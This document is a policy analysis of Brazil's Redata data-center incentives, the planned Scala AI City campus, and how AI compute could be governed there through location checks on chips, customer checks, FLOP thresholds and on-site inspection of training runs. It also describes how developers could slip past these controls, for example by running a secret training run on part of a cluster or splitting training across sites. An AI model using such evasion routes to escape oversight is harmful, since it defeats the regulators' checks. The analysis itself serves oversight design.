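More than two months after Lula signed the law, companies still could not use it. The lower house had required "clean or renewable" electricity. The Senate changed this to "renewable or low-emission" and deleted the draft's definition of low emission, leaving the government to decide whether natural gas qualifies.

The ministries of finance and the environment opposed gas because the tax relief was supposed to reward renewable energy. The Ministry of Mines and Energy supported it, and the gas industry argued that data centers need a steady supply that wind and sun can't guarantee. By 24 November 2026 the ministries had agreed on a criterion and were waiting for Lula's final decision, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers*. They had settled everything else more than a month earlier. Companies following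 the talks thought the government could have dealt with energy in a separate rule.

The delay is expensive because much of the tax relief is about to expire. Machado Meyer's *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata* explains that the PIS, Cofins and IPI benefits end on 31 December 2026, when a tax reform replaces those taxes. Only the import duty relief lasts five years. The tax authority originally estimated that Redata would cost the government R$5.2 billion in 2026 but only R$1 billion in 2027. Scala AI City has no building in which a tenant could install computers before the deadline, so it will miss the most generous part of the program.

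The remaining relief could still be useful because import duties on at least 17 categories of Redata equipment recently rose from an average of 7 percent to 13 percent, as Brasscom, the technology industry's association, calculates. But the government has not yet decided how to judge whether an imported product has a Brazilian equivalent, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Entenda o que atrai data centers ao Brasil* (2026), and manufacturers in Brazil want the protection that this limit gives them.

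Redata shows little sign so far of speeding up construction. Machado da Costa (2026) reports in *Redata atrai investidores, mas não acelera obras de data centers* that only 4 percent of respondents to a survey by GRI, a network of property and infrastructure executives, named earlier projects as Redata's main effect. However, the survey took place before the regulations existed, and respondents who chose another main effect may still expect some projects to start sooner. EPE, the energy planner, expects the incentives to bring demand forward. EPE and two other energy bodies already project that Brazilian data centers will need 5.6 GW by 2030 and 20 GW within ten years.

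### Electricity, jobs and profits

Critics see a familiar pattern in which Brazil supplies cheap electricity and land while foreign companies keep the profits and control. The Fortaleza area, which includes Pecém, already specializes in processing for customers overseas.

A rough calculation supports part of this complaint. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, uses about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about US$900 at US$60 per megawatt-hour. Renting the chip out all year at US$2 an hour would bring in about US$17,500. Both prices are assumptions, but on any plausible figures the electricity would cost a small fraction of the revenue. Scala would also collect rent. Most of the rest would go to the tenant, but much of that would ultimately go to Nvidia to pay for the chip.

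Lins (2026) reports in *Data centers* that researchers also question how many jobs data centers create. The industry answers with a study by the Fundação Getúlio Vargas (FGV), which Scala Data Centers promoted in a press release, *FGV Study Identifies Brazil's Potential to Become a Global Digital Infrastructure Hub* (2026). In the study's most ambitious scenario, as Fialho summarized it in TeleSíntese's *Data centers* (2026), Brazilian capacity would grow from about 1 GW to 13.7 GW by 2035, attracting R$2.3 trillion to R$3.7 trillion in investment and creating more than 230,000 permanent jobs.

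Only about 60,000 of those jobs would be in the data centers. This is fewer than five per megawatt, or about 250 for the first phase in Eldorado do Sul, and each job would require at least R$38 million of investment. The other 176,000 would be at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages, and are harder to predict. The industry's own figures support the critics on the number of permanent jobs relative to investment, although 250 skilled jobs would matter in such a small town.

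Folha de S.Paulo asked Fialho whether data centers in Brazil might face the kind of opposition they met in the 2026 US midterm elections. He replied that the countries are too different, because the United States processes 62 times as much data. This is a fair answer for Brazil's present data centers, but not for a campus as large as the one Scala hopes to build.

### How unevenly countries share compute

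In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide the question of who has compute into three: how much of it is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. They examined nine cloud providers that together have about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centers. The 132 regions with AI accelerators were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had equipment suitable for training AI models.

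The count shows which countries have any such equipment but not how much, since it treats small and giant regions the same. It also leaves out machines that companies keep for their own use. But estimates of capacity show geographic concentration too. North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for over 90 percent of leading companies' projected AI computing capacity, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026).

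Researchers sort countries into three groups by their computing capacity, as *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains. Countries in the "Compute North" have enough infrastructure to develop AI, those in the "Compute South" can mainly run models that others have developed, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful capacity. Under this classification, a large campus could move a country from South to North even if foreigners owned every chip in it.

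### Where to train and run frontier models

The dispute over where to put the computers for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, often mixes up training a model with running it for users. A training cluster can be on any continent because no user is waiting for an answer. But its chips exchange data constantly and need very fast links to one another, which favors a few huge sites. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per task, and companies can spread the work over many places.

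How close a data center must be to its users depends on the service. Rafael Garrido, chief executive of 247 Data Centers, told S&P Global that AI agents need to be near users because they have to answer immediately. That is true of a voice assistant or a system that controls machinery. But a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer, and an agent may work for hours, so the 80-millisecond delay that Scala promises to North America would hardly matter for them.

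For security reasons, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule aimed in part to concentrate frontier compute in the United States and close allied countries. The AI company Anthropic supported the rule. The policy makes most sense for training, because training a model in Texas does not make it slower for users in Brazil. But Brazil does lose influence, because a government with no large cluster on its territory has little to bargain with.

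Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the Trump administration favor spreading American technology widely so that China does not win the market. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) presents an earlier version of this idea. It argues that easy access to American cloud services makes foreign developers rely on American software and gives them less reason to build their own with less US oversight. Market share depends mostly on the services people use, so this is a good argument for data centers that run models in Brazil. It is a weaker argument for training models there, because a company can sell a model in São Paulo no matter where it was trained. The November 2026 rule, which exempts American companies, only partly fits this approach.

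Lula's government wants Brazil to have its own AI computing capacity, and Brasscom endorsed Lula's data sovereignty argument in its *Carta aberta ao Congresso Nacional pela aprovação do Redata* (2026). *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that companies could train advanced models in developing countries, and that governments keen on data sovereignty might force them to if the local data is too valuable for the companies to give up. It uses India as an example. Brazil would have less leverage because a frontier training cluster needs chips that only a few companies can supply, mostly under US license.

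CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from pursuing sovereignty, and that a state can control some parts of its AI supply while relying on foreigners for others. Brazil, for example, could buy access to frontier models abroad and keep enough computers at home to run essential public services on models whose weights anyone can download. Those computers would need far less than a gigawatt. One server with eight H100s can run many such models, and Redata's domestic share of the first phase would equal nearly 500 of these servers, unless the operator chose to pay for research instead.

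## What large campuses mean for proposals to govern AI compute

Compute governance means regulating AI through control over AI chips and data centers, or through information about them. Export licenses and tax conditions mostly take effect before the computers are switched on. Some researchers and legislators also want governments to monitor the computers once they are running, which would have to happen at campuses like Scala's.

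*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through compute. Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, but compute is easier to control for four reasons. Large amounts of it are detectable, because thousands of chips need a big building and a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and rate their speed. And only a few companies can make the chips.

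### The four properties in Eldorado do Sul

Scala AI City would be hard to hide because it would have its own substation on a 525-kilovolt line. But a substation can also supply an aluminum smelter, so its presence doesn't show that a site is used for AI, or what its computers are computing. It can also be unclear who uses a site. Epoch AI's list of large sites, as republished by AIAIAI.FYI, names no user for the site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, and marks the users of Microsoft's Fairwater sites only as "likely".

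As Sastry and colleagues point out, whoever possesses the chips can easily exclude a user by disconnecting the chips from the network or the power supply. In Eldorado do Sul, that would be the tenant. Scala could also cut the power, but this would shut down every customer in the hall, not only the one a regulator was worried about. The US government can refuse to license new chips, but that does nothing to stop those already installed.

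Someone inside the building can also count the chips easily, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. The same 39,000 H100s could train one large model, answer questions for millions of people or sit idle.

The concentration of chip suppliers helps other governments control AI compute more than it helps Brazil's. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center graphics chips. Google and Amazon now design accelerators too, but TSMC makes them. Brazil has no company at any of these stages of the supply chain, so its control has to come from the data center site.

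### Who knows what in a leased building

No single company at a colocation campus has full information about what happens there. The table assumes that a cloud company leases space from Scala and rents computing power to AI developers.

| Party | What it can observe | What it could do for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Total power and how it varies | Report a large new load |
| Scala, as landlord | Racks, heat and power in each hall | Confirm the amount of equipment; let inspectors into the building |
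| Cloud company, as tenant | Customers, chips rented, hours and network traffic | Check customers; report likely training runs; give inspectors access to servers |
| AI developer, as customer | The model, its data and the exact compute used | Report the training run and its safety tests |

The grid operator might notice a long training run, because training tends to keep power use high day and night, while the power used to serve users rises and falls with demand. This would be a hint at most, since a tenant can train models and serve users at the same time.

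The cloud company is much better placed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They could secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Their billing and operating systems already hold much of the necessary information. A cloud company can estimate whether a customer is training a model, and how much compute the job has used, from the number of chips, the hours used and the traffic between the chips, without reading the customer's code or data.

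This works less well if the tenant develops AI itself. A company that trains its own model on its own chips has no customer to check and would be reporting on itself. Scala's power readings would then be one of the few independent checks, and a regulator could rely on them only if the law or the lease gave it the right to see them.

### How long a large training run would take

Several laws and proposals define a large training run by its total number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common threshold is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOPs per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic training run might achieve 40 percent of that. For the first phase, the calculation is:

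39,000 chips × 10^15 FLOPs per second × 0.4 = 1.56 × 10^19 FLOPs per second

10^26 ÷ (1.56 × 10^19) = 6.4 million seconds, or about 74 days.

The 1.8 GW stage, with its 1.07 million or so H100s, would need less than three days.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is practical for the first phase, because a regulator that learned of a run in its second week could still ask questions before it ended. At 1.8 GW, about 30 such runs could finish before a quarterly report arrived. Either developers would have to give notice before starting a run, or regulators would have to track who controls the chips, regardless of use. The November 2026 rule takes the second approach. Its limit for Chinese customers is about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOPs.

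Electricity readings offer a rough check on whether a tenant has completed a large training run. Running 54 MW for 74 days takes about 96 gigawatt-hours. If a tenant with H100s used only a quarter of that, it almost certainly did not complete a run of 10^26 FLOPs in the building. High consumption would not prove that it did, because serving users also takes a lot of power.

### Thresholds in Europe, the United States and Brazil

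The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The first phase of Scala AI City could do that much computation in about a week, and the 1.8 GW stage in under seven hours. The act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, even if it trained the model in Brazil.

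In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOPs. It also covered clusters capable of 10^20 FLOPs per second, which the first phase of Scala AI City would not have reached even at its theoretical maximum. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two state laws have since adopted the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. SB 53 requires developers above the threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to announce training runs in advance.

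Brazil has no AI law of this kind yet. The Senate approved the main bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house in March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's record. The lower house postponed its vote until after the October 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By 1 October it had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the lower house on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

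The Senate's version of the bill would do little to reveal what happens in a data center. *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a study by FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, says the bill classifies AI systems by their uses and effects. High-risk systems include hiring software and systems that control the power supply. The companies that develop, distribute or use a system assess its risk themselves. The bill also sets obligations for general-purpose AI with systemic risk, but defines that risk by its effects on fundamental rights, according to DataGuidance. A landlord like Scala does not develop, distribute or use its tenants' AI systems, so the bill would give it no duties for what they run.

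### Verifying where chips are

Members of the US Congress have focused on where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate bill would require, within 180 days, that exported AI chips have a way to verify their location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. License holders would also have to report chips that were diverted or tampered with.

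*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) favors locating chips by signal delay, a method developers have demonstrated on H100s. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If a chip answers a server in Porto Alegre within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometers away, so it must be in Brazil or at sea. A chip in Beijing would need more than 120 milliseconds. A slow answer proves little, however, because networks are often congested.

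The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment starts with a government assessment of possible security mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). By mid-July, the Senate was also preparing to add the act to its defense bill, though much about the defense bill was still undecided, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

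Brazil would have to let chips on its territory respond to these challenges, and probably host a few of the servers that send them. In return, it could ask for easier licenses, since location checks reduce the risk of diversion that led to its listing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that the checks would let American companies export more.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new feature to compromise the systems the chips power. The danger depends on the design, because a signed answer to a challenge gives attackers less to exploit than a command that can disable the chip. Brazil would therefore have good reason to accept signed answers but refuse a disabling command.

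Even perfect location checks would not show who is using a chip remotely.

### Checking customers

Customer checks address remote access directly. Before renting out a large amount of compute, a provider would find out who the customer is, who owns it and roughly what it plans to use the compute for. US export rules already encourage such checks. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its license requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A provider in Brazil therefore needs to check who owns a customer as well as the name on the contract.

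BIS has made customer checks a condition of licenses to export chips to China. Under its January 2026 rule on chips like the H200, exporters must list the intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. They must also verify that the cloud provider limits remote access and transfers of model weights. BIS could attach similar conditions to licenses for Brazil. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese companies from the rest.

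At Scala AI City, the tenant would have to do most of the customer checks. Scala could check who owns the tenant and use the lease to require the tenant to check its own customers. Brazil could make such checks compulsory above a certain amount of compute, which would exempt small companies and universities.

In exchange, Brazil could ask for copies of the monthly reports that exporters file with BIS on American companies' chips in the country. Otherwise the US government may know more than the Brazilian government about the accelerators in Eldorado do Sul. Brazil could also ask BIS to speed up licenses for Brazilian cloud companies that pass an audit of their customer checks. Faster licenses would reduce these companies' disadvantage against American competitors.

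### Inspecting large training runs

International verification is the most ambitious proposal. Countries would agree on rules for large training runs, and each would need evidence that the others were complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to get this evidence. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues say that much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing.

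One possible procedure starts with a declaration of every large cluster and every large training run. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors pick a few stretches of training at random, repeat them on trusted computers and check whether they get the same result. They also look for chips doing undeclared work.

Inspectors would not need to check every chip. Suppose a tenant used a tenth of its chips for a secret run, and an inspection always revealed what a chip was doing. The chance that a random sample of 44 chips would include none from the secret run is 0.9^44, or about 1 percent. Timing the inspections is harder. A tenth of the first phase would need two years to reach 10^26 FLOPs, but a tenth of the 1.8 GW stage would need only 27 days.

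In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a much stricter proposal. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs and require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s. Scala AI City's first phase could exceed that training limit in 18 hours, so inspectors would need to be on site almost permanently.

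Brazil would have to give foreign inspectors a legal right to enter, and both Scala and its tenant would have to let them in. Nuclear inspections are a useful precedent. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear material through a joint agency since the early 1990s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects both. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the international inspectors see all of its uranium centrifuges, saying it had to protect its technology, and the two sides compromised. Tenants would probably make the same argument about their models. As a host, Brazil could ask for its own inspectors on the team, access to the findings and a guaranteed supply of chips as long as it complied.

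### Objections and replies

Algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute for the same result. If the amount fell by two thirds every year, work that now takes the first phase 74 days would take it about eight days after two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models that it was meant to catch. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each cut brings in more companies, many of them harmless. A better defense of compute governance is that the largest clusters also benefit from efficient algorithms, so the most capable models will probably still come from them. This defense does not apply to small, specialized models that are dangerous in one field, and Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance would miss them.

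Companies can also spread training over many sites. Ten buildings of 5.4 MW have as much computing power as the first phase, and each looks like an ordinary data center. Slow links between sites make training less efficient, but better methods are reducing this loss. Regulators can respond by adding up the compute for each model or developer instead of each building, as the EU threshold already does. But if the buildings are in several countries, the governments have to share records, and they currently have few arrangements for this.

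The growing use of compute after the main training run is a more serious problem for thresholds. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and many models work better with more computing time for each answer. California's law counts later training toward its 10^26 threshold, but no training threshold can count the compute used to run a finished model. Large campuses therefore matter more to regulators, because serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents also takes many chips. This shift favors rules based on how much compute a company controls over rules based on single training runs.

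From Brazil's point of view, the hardest objection to answer is that governing AI through chips gives most influence to the countries that control their supply. The United States could demand inspections in Eldorado do Sul as a condition of a chip license, while Brazil has no comparable way to demand them in Texas. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance and recommend legal safeguards and limits on what the controls may cover. Safeguards would help against abuse, but the inequality would remain unless the same inspections applied to American sites. Unequal terms could also push countries toward Chinese suppliers, as Microsoft's Brad Smith warned about the Diffusion Rule.

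### Whether more host countries weaken oversight

Each new host country adds a legal system, a set of officials and a possible gap in the rules. On the other hand, a few very large campuses are easier to monitor than thousands of server rooms. This supports Scala's case less than it seems to, because a hyperscaler that did not put 39,000 accelerators in Eldorado do Sul would most likely put them in another large campus, perhaps in Texas, where they would be just as easy to monitor.

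The effect therefore depends on the tenant. An American company would remain answerable to US authorities, and Brazil would gain the power to enter the building, so two governments could oversee the chips instead of one. With a Brazilian cloud company, the US government would decide whether to license the chips, but Brazil would be responsible for day-to-day supervision, and it has no rules on large amounts of compute. Adding a host country without such rules weakens oversight somewhat, and the effect would be much greater at 1.8 GW than at 54 MW.

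Brazil could change this at fairly low cost by requiring large data centers to report how much compute they contain and who controls it. Congress has had two chances to do so, with Redata, which sets conditions on electricity, water and research, and with the AI bill, which covers what AI systems do to people. The bill's rapporteur in the lower house, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wanted Congress to prioritize the data center incentives but ruled out putting them in the AI bill, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Separating them made sense for passing the tax relief, but neither text addresses who uses the chips or for what. That will be easier to settle before Scala signs a tenant, because the lease can still include a reporting duty and the tenant can factor it into the price.
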